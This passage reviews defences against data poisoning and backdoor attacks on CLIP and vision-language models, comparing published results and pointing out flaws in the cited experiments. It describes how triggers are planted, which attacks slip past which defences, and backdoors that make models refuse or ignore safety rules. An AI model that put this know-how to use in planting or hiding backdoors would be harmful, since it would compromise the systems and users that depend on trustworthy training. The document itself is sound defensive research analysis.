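| Method | ImageNet, zero-shot | CIFAR-10, zero-shot | Mean, zero-shot | ImageNet, linear probe | Mean, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
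| CLIP | 9.6% | 34.9% | 10.4% | 22.2% | 48.8% |
| RoCLIP | 6.63% | 30.14% | 9.3% | 24.09% | 54.7% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.87% | 39.7% | 11.7% | 24.53% | 51.3% |
| OTCCLIP | 10.50% | 41.90% | 13.1% | 25.40% | 56.7% |

OTCCLIP has the highest means, and it keeps RoCLIP's gain in linear-probe accuracy without its loss in zero-shot accuracy. However, the figures for the other methods match those in the earlier RoCLIP and SafeCLIP papers to the decimal, so they probably come from those papers and not from new runs under the same conditions. In the longer, 64-epoch run by Yang and colleagues, SafeCLIP's zero-shot accuracy was higher than OTCCLIP's on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

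### Attack success

| Dataset and training | Targeted | BadNet | Label-consistent | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1M, CLIP | 93.75% | 93.25% | 71.0% | 99.30% | 97.42% |
| CC1M, RoCLIP | 56.25% | 11.72% | 5.31% | 23.71% | 26.27% |
| CC1M, SafeCLIP | 6.25% | 0% | 0% | 5.47% | 3.43% |
| CC1M, OTCCLIP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| MSCOCO, CLIP | 68.75% | 31.0% | 67.96% | 92.50% | 11.72% |
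| MSCOCO, RoCLIP | 43.75% | 5.63% | 11.50% | 43.60% | 7.20% |
| MSCOCO, SafeCLIP | 25% | 0.33% | 0% | 36.67% | 2.67% |
| MSCOCO, OTCCLIP | 6.25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On Visual Genome, OTCCLIP reduced the success rate of all five attacks to 0%. The abstract's claim of "0% in most cases" is accurate, but the body of the paper claims 0% on every dataset. The success rates for targeted attacks are all multiples of 6.25%, which suggests that 16 images were attacked. On MSCOCO, that would mean OTCCLIP failed on one image and SafeCLIP on four.

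RoCLIP and SafeCLIP did much worse here than in Yang and colleagues' experiments. RoCLIP also let through more Blended, WaNet and label-consistent attacks than it did in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*.

Heavier poisoning could explain the difference, but the paper gives conflicting rates. It first gives 0.05% for targeted poisoning on all datasets. It later gives 0.5% for every attack on CC1M, and 0.5% for targeted attacks and 5% for backdoors on the other two datasets. At 0.5%, SafeCLIP is outside the range Yang and colleagues designed it for, and Zhang and colleagues note that it puts more than 70% of the clean data in the risky set. Yet Zhang and colleagues' BadNet attack on undefended CLIP succeeded 31.0% of the time on MSCOCO, the same figure that Yang and colleagues reported at 0.05%. It would be strange if raising the rate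 a hundredfold, to 5%, made no difference. The ranking of the three defences may well be right, but it's unclear what poisoning rate it applies to.

### What transport adds, and what it costs

The ablations, which remove one part at a time, give cleaner evidence because the other settings stay fixed.

| OTCCLIP on CC1M | CIFAR-10, zero-shot | ImageNet, zero-shot | ImageNet, linear probe | Targeted attack success |
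|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.90% | 10.50% | 25.40% | 0% |
| Matching by whole vectors | 36.47% | 8.60% | 23.19% | 12.5% |
| No patch-to-word loss | 39.62% | 9.70% | 24.10% | 0% |
| No loss within images and captions | 40.15% | 10.63% | 23.37% | 0% |
| No CLIP loss | 32.70% | 7.39% | 21.51% | 25.0% |

Transport-based matching is the most important new part. Without it, zero-shot accuracy falls by about two points on ImageNet and more than five on CIFAR-10. Its security benefit is less certain, because the 12.5% figure represents two images out of 16. The two alignment losses have little effect on the attack. The targeted attack's success rate was 0% with pools of 1,024, 2,048 and 10,000 captions, and the larger pools improved accuracy slightly on some tests.

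With batches of 256 images and a pool of 10,000 captions, OTCCLIP must solve 2.56 million small transport problems per rematched batch. An epoch of OTCCLIP took 2 hours 7 minutes, compared with 1 hour 23 minutes for RoCLIP and 4 hours 11 minutes for SafeCLIP. The SafeCLIP time is surprising, because Yang and colleagues found that it took only about 30% longer than plain CLIP. Zhang and colleagues say SafeCLIP is slow because it trains on both the original and the altered copies of the risky data.

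They also tested an attacker who knows about OTCCLIP and optimises the trigger to lower the transport cost between the triggered images and their false captions. The attack succeeded 0% of the time on MSCOCO and Visual Genome. They give no success rate for the same attack on undefended CLIP, so it may have failed because the trigger was weak. The attacker also has to optimise the trigger on another model's features, which may differ from those of a model trained from scratch.

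### Where the features come from

OTCCLIP takes its patch and token vectors from the model being trained on the poisoned data, so comparing patches with words doesn't help once the poison has made those vectors wrong. In the worked example, suppose training has raised the similarity between the cat patch and "banana" from 0.1 to 0.8. The false caption's cost then falls from 0.50 to 0.15, close to the true caption's 0.10. At a similarity of 0.95, it falls to 0.075, and optimal transport matches the image with the false caption.

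In the appendix's algorithm, OTCCLIP first rematches captions after a full epoch of training on the original pairs, which can already be too late to prevent poisoning. Its learning rate is a tenth of SafeCLIP's normal one, which should make the model learn false pairs more slowly. Zhang and colleagues report that both higher and lower learning rates reduced accuracy and made targeted attacks more successful, so the protection depends partly on the learning rate.

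Transport may still have an advantage against small triggers. A ResNet-50 encoder produces 49 patches for an image of the usual size, so a trigger that fills one patch has about 2% of the weight. In an eight-token caption, "banana" has 12.5%, most of which must be matched to the rest of the picture. A single vector for the whole image doesn't limit the trigger's influence in this way, which fits Carlini and Terzis's finding that a small patch outweighed nearly everything else. The advantage shrinks if the trigger also affects how the encoder represents neighbouring patches, and it disappears for Blended and WaNet triggers, which cover the whole image.

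Semantic Shield gets its descriptions from outside the poisoned model, so the poison can't corrupt them in the same way. But its user has to trust Vicuna, the encoders that choose the five details, and the pre-trained image encoder. The choice of language model seems to matter little, since the supplement to *Semantic Shield* reports nearly the same results with Mistral, a smaller model. Producing the details for Flickr30k with Mistral took 30 minutes. At that speed, 400 million captions would take nearly two months on the same hardware.

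The way the method selects details may weaken the defence. When a photograph of a cat is paired with a caption about bananas, the method keeps the five of 25 banana details that best fit the photograph, which makes the poisoned pair look better matched than it is. An attacker can also write a caption that manipulates the language model, a risk that Ishmam and Thomas leave to future work. They add that the method may work poorly on charts and abstract text, which lack clear visual details.

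### When the caption fits

Both methods assume that something in a poisoned caption disagrees with the image. In a label-consistent attack the caption fits the image, so Vicuna lists details that are in the picture and the pair gets a high weight, while in OTCCLIP the patches and words match closely. Ishmam and Thomas did not test such an attack. Zhang and colleagues found that it had a success rate of 0% on all three datasets, but, as with RoCLIP, the premise of the defence doesn't explain why. Attackers can also reword captions to remove details that don't fit, as in *ToxicTextCLIP*.

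## 2025, protecting models that answer questions about images

The CLIP defences all compare images with captions, in whole or in parts. Models that answer questions about images need other defences, because they write text instead of matching it to images. Such a model joins an image encoder, often CLIP's, to a language model through an adapter, a small network that converts image vectors into a form the language model can use. Developers then apply instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples containing an image, an instruction or question, and the desired answer.

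An attacker adds a trigger to the image, the question or both, and replaces the answer. For image $x$, question $q$ and answer tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{it}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x,q)
$$

Unlike CLIP's loss, this one doesn't depend on the other examples in the batch, and it contains no image-caption pair to rematch.

A fixed answer is also easy to learn. Suppose the attacker's answer is "you have been hacked", and partway through training the model gives the first word a probability of 0.01 and each later word 0.9. The first word then contributes 4.6 to the loss, and the other three contribute 0.3 in total. The model mainly still has to learn the link between the trigger and the first word.

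### How easily the poison takes hold

The benchmark *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested 12 attacks on two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with 7 billion parameters. Its clean tuning set had 20,000 examples, so a poisoning rate of about 1% means roughly 200 examples. The attacks had five goals, including making the model refuse to answer, ignore its safety rules, or name the wrong object ("concept substitution"). The table gives attack success for two of these goals.

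| Trigger | LLaVA, refusal | LLaVA, wrong object | Qwen, refusal | Qwen, wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (BadNets-T) | 100% | 73.0% | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| Image patch (BadNets-I) | 0% | 17.1% | 5.2% | 19.9% |
| Blended | 97.3% | 70.2% | 64.3% | 36.3% |
| Image and text (VL-Trojan) | 100% | 68.3% | 100% | 55.9% |

Text triggers were the most reliable. When VL-Trojan put triggers in both the image and the question, the text trigger alone produced a refusal 100% of the time on LLaVA and Qwen, and the image trigger alone never did. A defence that checks only images would miss the text trigger that causes these refusals.

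The patch needed a higher poisoning rate, and at 5% it produced refusals 99.3% of the time. Freezing everything except the image encoder didn't prevent this, as the refusal rate was still 99.8%.

### RobustIT

Xun, Liang and colleagues introduced RobustIT in *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (2025). It keeps every training example and changes how the model learns from them. They used Otter, a model with a frozen CLIP image encoder and a mostly frozen language model of about 1 billion parameters. Training changes only the adapter and the layers that convert words to vectors and back. They assumed the usual threat model, with at most 5% of the data poisoned and no separate clean dataset for the defender.

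RobustIT's first part, input diversity regularisation, adds a loss term. Write $H(x)$ for the adapter's output, $E(q)$ for the question's vectors, and $A^v$ and $A^t$ for random alterations of images and text:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{imc}} = \mathbb{E}_x\lVert H(x)-H(A^v(x))\rVert_2^2 + \mathbb{E}_q\lVert E(q)-E(A^t(q))\rVert_2^2
$$

Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{it}}+\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{imc}}$, with $\alpha=2$ in the best setting. The alterations are colour changes and horizontal flips for images, and token deletion and synonym replacement for text. Xun and colleagues designed $\mathcal{L}_{\text{imc}}$ to stop the model from relying on the exact form of a trigger. They had observed that small changes to a trigger's position, colour or word order greatly weaken an attack, while the model still answers clean inputs correctly.

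The formula only partly supports this reasoning. It is satisfied when the model gives the same vector to an image with a patch in the left corner and to its mirror image, which has the patch in the right corner. A model could do this by ignoring the patch or by recognising it in both corners.

The second part, anomalous activation regularisation, is a mask on the adapter. It should stop the model from storing the backdoor in a few weights that respond unusually strongly to the trigger. For each feature channel $d$, RobustIT computes a score from the average size of the responses in a batch and keeps a running average $g_d$:

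$$
b_d = -\operatorname{mean}|X_d|, \qquad g_d \leftarrow \beta g_d + (1-\beta)b_d, \qquad M_d = \begin{cases}1 & g_d \text{ among the highest } \lfloor\gamma D\rfloor\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

Here $D$ is the number of channels. The minus sign means the mask keeps the weakest channels and switches off the strongest. At the chosen $\gamma = 0.5$, it switches off half of the channels.

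The mask probably removes channels that respond strongly to images in general, rather than singling out those that respond to the trigger. With 1% poison and batches of 16, only about one batch in seven contains a poisoned example. If that example raises a channel's response from 0.5 to 5, the batch average rises to 0.78, but at $\beta = 0.9$ the running average moves by only 0.03.

### Attack success and caption quality

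Xun and colleagues tested seven attacks on image captioning at a poisoning rate of 1%. A higher CIDEr score means the model's captions agree more closely with those written by people.

| Attack | Flickr30k attack success, ordinary | Flickr30k attack success, RobustIT | Flickr30k CIDEr, ordinary | Flickr30k CIDEr, RobustIT | MSCOCO attack success, ordinary | MSCOCO attack success, RobustIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
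| None | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.1 | 54.1 | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| BadNet | 13.9% | 0.0% | 35.9 | 38.2 | 15.6% | 0.9% |
| SIG | 26.7% | 0.0% | 36.7 | 39.4 | 32.3% | 0.9% |
| Blended | 90.6% | 0.8% | 34.5 | 38.7 | 95.4% | 0.9% |
| SSBA | 84.8% | 0.0% | 20.2 | 35.4 | 81.4% | 0.9% |
| FTrojan | 60.9% | 0.1% | 34.8 | 39.4 | 60.5% | 1.1% |
| TrojVQA | 99.0% | 0.1% | 37.4 | 38.3 | 98.6% | 0.92% |
| VL-Trojan | 97.2% | 3.4% | 38.9 | 41.3 | 99.1% | 0.44% |

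On MSCOCO, models never trained on poisoned data also gave the attacker's response about 1% of the time, so RobustIT removed essentially all of the effect. Caption quality improved in every reported Flickr30k result. But RobustIT scored 54.1 after training on clean data and at most 41.3 after training on poisoned data. The paper doesn't explain this gap, which doesn't appear with ordinary tuning.

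The threat model allows five times as much poison as the experiments used. This matters most for patches, which barely worked at 1% in either RobustIT's tests or *BackdoorVLM*. The experiments also covered only captioning and compared RobustIT only with ordinary tuning.

The ablation used VL-Trojan on MSCOCO. Ordinary tuning gave a lower attack success rate here than in the main results, so the two set-ups must differ.

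| Training | Attack success | CIDEr | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.92% | 69.2 | 1,206 s |
| Mask only | 7.96% | 74.8 | 1,203 s |
| Input diversity only | 3.28% | 67.1 | 1,359 s |
| Both | 0.58% | 74.4 | 1,373 s |

Either part alone stops most attacks. The mask also makes up for the caption quality lost to the diversity term. The mask-only results, however, almost exactly match those of a separate run with $\beta = 1$. At that value, the printed formula never updates $g$, so the mask would stay as it started. Values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5, which do update $g$, left attack success at 16% to 25%. The mask clearly helps, but these results give little reason to think it works by tracking abnormal responses.

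### Finding poisoned examples by attention

Other defences look for poison in the tuned model's attention weights, which set how much each input token contributes to the next word. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, found that a patch draws most of the image attention to itself. Their method, BYE, works as follows:

1. Tune the model on all the data, including the poison.
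2. For each example and layer, take the attention from the first answer token to the image tokens and compute its entropy, $H = -\sum_t a_t\log a_t$.
3. Fit two bell curves to each layer's entropies and keep the layers where $|\mu_1-\mu_2|/\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$ is at least 2, which means that the curves are well separated.
4. Average each example's entropy over those layers, discard the low-entropy group and tune again on the rest.

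LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into 576 tokens. Attention spread evenly over all of them has an entropy of $\log 576$, about 6.4. If it is spread evenly over only the four tokens under a patch, the entropy falls to about 1.4.

Rong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the examples with a small black square. They tested on questions about school science (ScienceQA), diagrams (IconQA) and satellite images (RSVQA), and on image captioning (Flickr30k). The clean score is CIDEr for Flickr30k and accuracy for the others.

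| Dataset | LLaVA attack success, no defence | LLaVA attack success, BYE | LLaVA clean score, no defence | LLaVA clean score, BYE | InternVL attack success, no defence | InternVL attack success, BYE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 97.32% | 0.05% | 91.72 | 89.64 | 97.12% | 8.97% |
| IconQA | 87.85% | 0.00% | 80.51 | 83.39 | 92.13% | 6.87% |
| Flickr30k | 82.80% | 1.40% | 71.03 | 70.62 | 76.60% | 12.40% |
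| RSVQA | 99.90% | 0.00% | 72.01 | 72.81 | 99.76% | 7.18% |

On Flickr30k with LLaVA, BYE missed about 200 of the 1,000 poisoned examples, which made up 2% of the remaining data, yet the attack almost never worked. This fits the benchmark's finding that a patch needs more than 1% poison. A text trigger at the same rate would probably still have worked. On RSVQA with InternVL, BYE missed only about two poisoned examples, but attack success was still 7.18%, so the missed examples probably didn't cause it.

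BYE is much weaker against triggers that cover the whole image. Liu, Fang and Cong (2026) point out in *TCAP* that a model can detect such a trigger by spreading its attention widely, so its attention entropy needn't fall. A trigger in the question may not concentrate the model's attention on one part of the image either.

TCAP instead measures how attention divides among the system instructions, the image and the question. A trigger shifts attention from the instructions to the image in a few attention heads (units that each compute their own attention weights), and from the image to the instructions in others. For each head, TCAP fits one to five bell curves to the share of attention given to the instructions, which the attacker can't change. It then selects the heads where the normal and abnormal groups overlap least and combines those heads' votes on each example.

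### Opposite assumptions about triggers

RobustIT assumes that altering an image disrupts the backdoor. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, assume the reverse, that a poisoned answer stays unusually constant when the image changes. They mask, shuffle or replace a random area covering 1% to 5% of each image and add three terms to the usual loss:

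$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} = \operatorname{mean}\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\rVert_2^2, \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cv}} = \operatorname{mean}\,\cos(p,\tilde p), \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}} = \operatorname{mean}\,\max(0,H_0-H(p))
$$

Here $\phi$ gives the model's internal features, $\tilde x$ is the altered input, $p$ and $\tilde p$ are the next-token probabilities for the original and altered inputs, and $H_0$ is a minimum entropy. The first term discourages reliance on small areas, the second pushes the two predictions apart, and the third keeps the model from becoming overconfident.

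Both assumptions may be right for the alterations used. A small random patch usually misses a trigger in the corner, while flipping or recolouring the whole image always changes the trigger. But the second term also penalises correct answers, since the answer should still be "two dogs" after a bit of grass disappears.

At 5% poisoning, this method reduced attack success on OpenFlamingo from 95–99% to 27–61% across six attacks and two datasets. Against BadNet on MSCOCO, the first term alone reduced attack success from 98.1% to 65.6%, adding the second reduced it to 53.7%, and using all three reduced it to 48.7%. On clean data, CIDEr fell from 98.9 to 89.4. These results are much weaker than RobustIT's, although the attacks here used five times as much poison.

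### Tuning further on clean data

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, found that more tuning on clean examples often doesn't remove a backdoor. On captioning with LLaVA-1.5, clean tuning left attack success above 83% for five of six attacks. On question answering with Qwen3-VL, it cut the Blended attack's success rate to 0.20%, but the score on clean inputs fell from 83.56 to 8.66.

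Their own method, OrthoPurify, repairs the weights after training. It briefly tunes the original model on 64 clean examples and compares the main directions of the resulting weight change with those of the suspect model's weight change. It then subtracts the directions found only in the suspect model. Attack success fell to 0% in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack in the main tests. Unlike RobustIT, OrthoPurify needs some clean data and the original weights.

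### Which earlier ideas carry over

BYE and TCAP show that separating suspect data also works for models that answer questions about images. Both sort examples with Gaussian mixtures, as SafeCLIP does, but they measure attention instead of image-text similarity.

ABL's penalty on samples learned too easily should suit these models better than it suits CLIP, because an answer's loss doesn't depend on the batch and poisoned examples often share one answer. But models also learn correct answers such as "yes" or "B" quickly, so ABL might unlearn those. This is an untested inference from the form of the loss. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) applies a version of UBT's idea, strengthening a backdoor before removing it, to text-only models. It merges the attacker's trigger with one the defender plants, then breaks the combined backdoor through further training.

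RoCLIP's caption pool probably wouldn't work for question answering, though no experiment here tests this. An answer has to fit both the image and the question. If the question is "How many dogs are there?", replacing "three" with the pool's best match for the image might give "a dog on the grass". A pool could still work for captioning, but the developer would need a separate model to match captions to images.

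Image-text similarity is probably also a poor measure of risk. Answers such as "Yes" and "B" don't resemble any picture, whether they are genuine or planted. An attacker can also append an advertisement to a correct answer, which would preserve much of the answer's similarity to the image. A fixed slogan in captioning data would be easier to spot.

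## 2025 to 2026, the defences tested side by side

Most results so far come from papers that introduced the defence they tested, each with its own data and settings. *BadCLIP++*, a February 2026 paper about a new attack, compared ABL, UBT, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP on one model and one poisoned dataset. The model was OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, and the dataset held 500,000 pairs from CC3M, 1,500 of them poisoned (0.3%). The target class was "banana". Each cell gives attack success, then clean accuracy on ImageNet.

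| Attack | No defence | ABL | UBT | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 59.69% | – / 47.21% | – / 59.12% | – / 58.32% | – / 20.94% |
| BadNet | 97.00% / 58.67% | 96.56% / 46.28% | 0.00% / 54.52% | 91.06% / 57.90% | 0.11% / 19.25% |
| Blended | 99.62% / 58.69% | 98.32% / 46.25% | 0.08% / 56.28% | 88.81% / 57.95% | 0.00% / 17.41% |
| WaNet | 98.37% / 58.42% | 99.80% / 46.48% | 0.00% / 50.12% | 63.46% / 57.99% | 0.02% / 17.35% |
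| SIG | 89.48% / 58.45% | 94.61% / 46.81% | 0.27% / 50.02% | 52.17% / 57.91% | 0.03% / 16.46% |

On these four attacks, only UBT removed the backdoor and left a usable model. In ten of the 13 attacks compared, attack success was higher with ABL than with no defence. RoCLIP helped somewhat against WaNet and SIG but hardly at all against the simple patch. These results contradict the paper's discussion, which credits ABL and RoCLIP as well as UBT with suppressing conventional attacks.

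### How the test ran each defence

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP are methods for training a model from scratch, but in this test they ran for ten epochs on a model already trained to match images with captions. Their learning rate was 0.000001, a five-hundredth of SafeCLIP's normal rate. The paper's appendix does not make clear whether the two methods started from the clean model or the backdoored one. ABL ran for ten epochs and UBT for five, both on a model that already had the backdoor.

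RoCLIP's result could depend on whether it started from a backdoored or a clean model. In a backdoored model, triggered images already lie near captions about bananas, so rematching would tend to preserve the backdoor. This would account for the 91.06%, which is hard to explain if RoCLIP started from a clean model.

This version of ABL, which flags the least similar 1% of pairs instead of those with the lowest loss, has little in common with the original. The appendix describes then retraining the model on the flagged pairs together with the original data, and does not mention gradient ascent. Taken literally, this procedure would expose the model to more of the poison. But ordinary retraining at such a low learning rate should not lower accuracy by 12 points, since plain fine-tuning on clean pairs at 4.5 times that rate lowered it by only about four. Gradient ascent on 5,000 mostly clean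 pairs would better explain the drop. Liu and colleagues did that in their test of ABL on CLIP, and accuracy also fell by more than ten points while the attack survived. Either way, the result is little evidence for or against ABL's original idea.

The poisoning rate was twice the 0.15% that Yang and colleagues allowed for backdoors when designing SafeCLIP, but below the 0.5% at which their warm-up stopped separating most of the poison. The higher rate doesn't seem to have helped the attacks, since none of the 13 succeeded more than 0.37% of the time against SafeCLIP.

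UBT's good result comes from a paper whose lead author helped to develop UBT. The method also reduced accuracy more here than in those papers. The drop averaged about 4.4 points over the 13 attacks and was more than eight points for WaNet and SIG. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) left UBT out of a similar comparison in *When Modalities Fail to Tango* because its code was unavailable and the experimental set-ups didn't match, so their work provides no independent check.

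### Low attack success at low accuracy

With SafeCLIP, BadNet's attack success rate is 0.11%, about what chance would give if the model spread triggered images evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The trigger therefore no longer works, but that may not mean much in a model with an accuracy of 15% to 21%.

A model with low accuracy can still have a working backdoor. Huang and colleagues trained a CLIP model from scratch on poisoned data, and it had a clean accuracy of 17.0% and an attack success rate of 100%. Low accuracy alone therefore does not explain SafeCLIP's low attack success rates. However, the model treated with SafeCLIP started at close to 60% accuracy and lost about two thirds of it. A procedure that erases so much may erase the backdoor along with everything else, without separating poisoned pairs from clean ones. A useful control would damage a backdoored model equally by some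 unrelated means and then test whether the trigger still works.

It is also unclear why SafeCLIP did so much damage, since RoCLIP used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs and lost only 1.4 points on unpoisoned data. SafeCLIP's unimodal warm-up may pull the encoders of a pre-trained model out of alignment, and the safe set may then be too small to realign them. SafeCLIP's result is useless in practice, because a developer who has OpenAI's clean model can get 59.69% without fine-tuning it.

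### RoCLIP and SafeCLIP trained from scratch

Huang and colleagues test these two defences more fairly, because they trained every model from scratch, for 30 epochs in their standard set-up. They could download only 2.3 million of CC3M's pairs because many links had expired. The poisoning rate was 0.01% for the patch and the targeted attack, 0.07% for the label-consistent attack and 0.1% for the others. "Nashville" is a colour filter applied to the whole picture, and the last backdoor combines three triggers with several target classes.

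| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% / 17.0% | 0.1% / 12.8% | 0.0% / 17.2% |
| Label-consistent | 95.0% / 17.1% | 0.0% / 12.7% | 19.9% / 17.0% |
| Nashville | 78.7% / 16.7% | 14.6% / 12.5% | 54.5% / 16.7% |
| WaNet | 83.8% / 16.2% | 13.4% / 12.6% | 9.4% / 17.4% |
| Blended | 75.9% / 16.8% | 51.4% / 12.2% | 53.6% / 17.6% |
| Three triggers | 74.7% / 16.2% | 13.9% / 12.2% | 30.9% / 17.1% |
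| Targeted | 100% / 16.8% | 100% / 15.2% | 100% / 17.2% |

SafeCLIP kept its accuracy here, so the accuracy collapse reported in *BadCLIP++* probably comes from applying it to a pre-trained model. SafeCLIP and RoCLIP both stopped the patch attack. But SafeCLIP did far worse against Blended than in its own paper, where attack success on CC3M was 0.3%, and RoCLIP did no better than SafeCLIP. Both defences failed against the targeted attack, but it was tested on only one image. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, that image had about 230 false captions, fewer than the 500 per image that SafeCLIP withstood in its paper's tests on a million pairs.

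Outside groups have now produced three sets of results for RoCLIP on the same three triggers. Chen and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of CC3M. Their model trained on clean data reached 59.69%, far higher than training on CC3M alone gives, so they must also have started from a pre-trained CLIP.

| RoCLIP tested by | Start | Patch | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadCLIP++* | pre-trained | 91.06% / 57.90% | 88.81% / 57.95% | 63.46% / 57.99% |
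| Chen and colleagues | pre-trained | 2.36% / 40.37% | 0.33% / 44.81% | 0.67% / 49.03% |
| Huang and colleagues | from scratch | 0.1% / 12.8% | 51.4% / 12.2% | 13.4% / 12.6% |

The two tests on pre-trained models seem to show a trade-off between removing the backdoor and preserving accuracy. In one, RoCLIP barely changed the model's accuracy but left most of the backdoor. In the other, it removed nearly all of the backdoor but lowered accuracy by 10 to 18 points. How strongly the training alters the model may therefore matter as much as the choice of method, and a single RoCLIP figure means little without the learning rate and the starting point.

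### Attacks designed to evade the defences

The *BadCLIP++* attack succeeded 98.67% of the time against UBT and 97.05% against RoCLIP, by breaking the assumption that poisoned images match their captions poorly. SafeCLIP held the attack's success rate to 0.37%, but clean accuracy was only 15.21%. The abstract's claim that attack success stayed above 99.90% under all 19 defences tested is therefore wrong. The paper's threat model also allows the attacker to control training, whereas SafeCLIP assumes the defender controls it.

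*ToxicTextCLIP* reports getting past RoCLIP and SafeCLIP through the captions, which breaks the same assumption from the text side.

### Finding the poison before training

An alternative is to remove suspected pairs and then train normally. Huang and colleagues do this by looking for images that sit in unusually empty regions of the model's vector space:

1. Train a CLIP model on the untrusted data in the ordinary way, backdoor included.
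2. Draw random batches of 2,048 pairs and compute the image and text vectors.
3. Score how isolated each image is compared with its 16 nearest neighbours.
4. Discard the highest-scoring images with their captions, and train a new model on the rest.

They tried several scores. The one they used for filtering is DAO (dimensionality-aware outlier detection). Write $d_k(x)$ for the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour and $\mathrm{NN}_k(x)$ for its $k$ nearest neighbours. Then

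$$
\mathrm{DAO}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(x)}\left(\frac{d_k(x)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}(o)}
$$

In the earlier example, an image at 0.6 had neighbours at 0.3, so the ratio alone gave a score of 2. DAO raises this ratio to the power $\mathrm{LID}(o)$, the local intrinsic dimension, which measures how fast the number of points grows with distance from $o$. If the points near the neighbours fill three dimensions, doubling the distance takes in eight times as many points, and the score becomes $2^3 = 8$.

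The method benefits from the low poisoning rates that make attacks on CLIP hard to notice. At 0.01%, a triggered image is the only triggered image in its batch about 80% of the time, so its neighbours are clean images far away from it. At higher rates, triggered images start to be one another's neighbours. DAO's ranking stayed nearly perfect up to a poisoning rate of 5% but got much worse at 10%, where a batch holds about 205 triggered images. Comparing each image with 256 neighbours instead of 16 restored the ranking, presumably because some of those neighbours then have to be clean.

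The researchers also tested the method against an attacker who knows it, controls the training, and trains the model to make triggered images look less isolated. Detection improved slightly. They argue that the attacker can disguise an image in only one neighbourhood, while random batches keep producing new neighbourhoods. They didn't test an attacker who has no control over training and would have to disguise the images through the data alone.

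### ABL's and SafeCLIP's signals as detectors

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the signals ABL and SafeCLIP rely on can identify poisoned pairs. For ABL, they ranked pairs by average loss over the first ten epochs, treating low loss as suspicious. For SafeCLIP, they used the image-text similarity after its warm-up. The first figure in each cell is the AUC, the probability that a poisoned pair gets a more suspicious score than a clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The second is the share of clean pairs a defender would have to discard to catch 95% of the poisoned pairs.

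| Attack | ABL's signal | SafeCLIP's signal | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 27.86% / 99.48% | 83.42% / 52.62% | 99.86% / 0.28% |
| Label-consistent | 63.50% / 87.06% | 46.93% / 98.03% | 97.06% / 11.45% |
| Blended | 60.07% / 90.01% | 57.01% / 74.06% | 99.88% / 0.03% |
| WaNet | 56.07% / 89.78% | 85.82% / 46.54% | 99.85% / 0.32% |
| Targeted | 55.37% / 89.25% | 81.71% / 60.42% | 99.96% / 0.06% |

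ABL's signal is nearly useless in CLIP. The researchers attribute this to the noise that random batches add to each pair's loss. Noise can explain figures near 50%, but not the 27.86% run, where poisoned pairs usually had a higher loss than clean ones, as expected from RoCLIP's gradient argument. The very low poisoning rate doesn't fully explain this reversal, because a different image encoder, a vision transformer (ViT), gave 29.19% for the patch at ten times the rate.

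The AUC understates how useful the signal is to SafeCLIP. SafeCLIP only needs the best-matched pairs, which were 17.8% of CC3M in its own paper, to be nearly free of poison, so it can work without ranking the whole dataset correctly. A signal that catches 95% of the patch poison while flagging about half of the clean pairs can be good enough. For Blended and Nashville, though, the signal was close to chance, and SafeCLIP did worst against these backdoors. The targeted attack doesn't fit this pattern, because the signal was fairly good and the defence still failed.

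DAO was weaker with the ViT encoder. Its AUC fell to 84.50% for Blended and 70.82% for the label-consistent attack, and catching 95% of the label-consistent poison would have meant discarding 79.76% of the clean pairs. The researchers suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on it. Dataset size had less effect. On CC12M, which has about 12 million pairs, DAO still scored 99.54% for the patch and 89.66% for the label-consistent attack.

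### Training on what is left

To test the filter as a defence, Huang and colleagues discarded the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained from scratch. In a second version, they added a unimodal loss with nearest neighbours, similar to SafeCLIP's. This made the comparison with RoCLIP and SafeCLIP fairer, because both train with unimodal losses, which are known to improve CLIP.

| Attack | No defence | Filter | Filter and unimodal loss |
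|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% / 17.0% | 0.0% / 16.2% | 0.0% / 17.4% |
| Label-consistent | 95.0% / 17.1% | 0.0% / 16.7% | 0.0% / 17.5% |
| Nashville | 78.7% / 16.7% | 9.6% / 16.1% | 0.3% / 17.4% |
| WaNet | 83.8% / 16.2% | 0.5% / 16.7% | 0.1% / 17.6% |
| Blended | 75.9% / 16.8% | 0.6% / 15.8% | 0.0% / 17.5% |
| Three triggers | 74.7% / 16.2% | 15.0% / 16.4% | 0.2% / 17.6% |
| Targeted | 100% / 16.8% | 0.0% / 16.3% | 0.0% / 17.7% |

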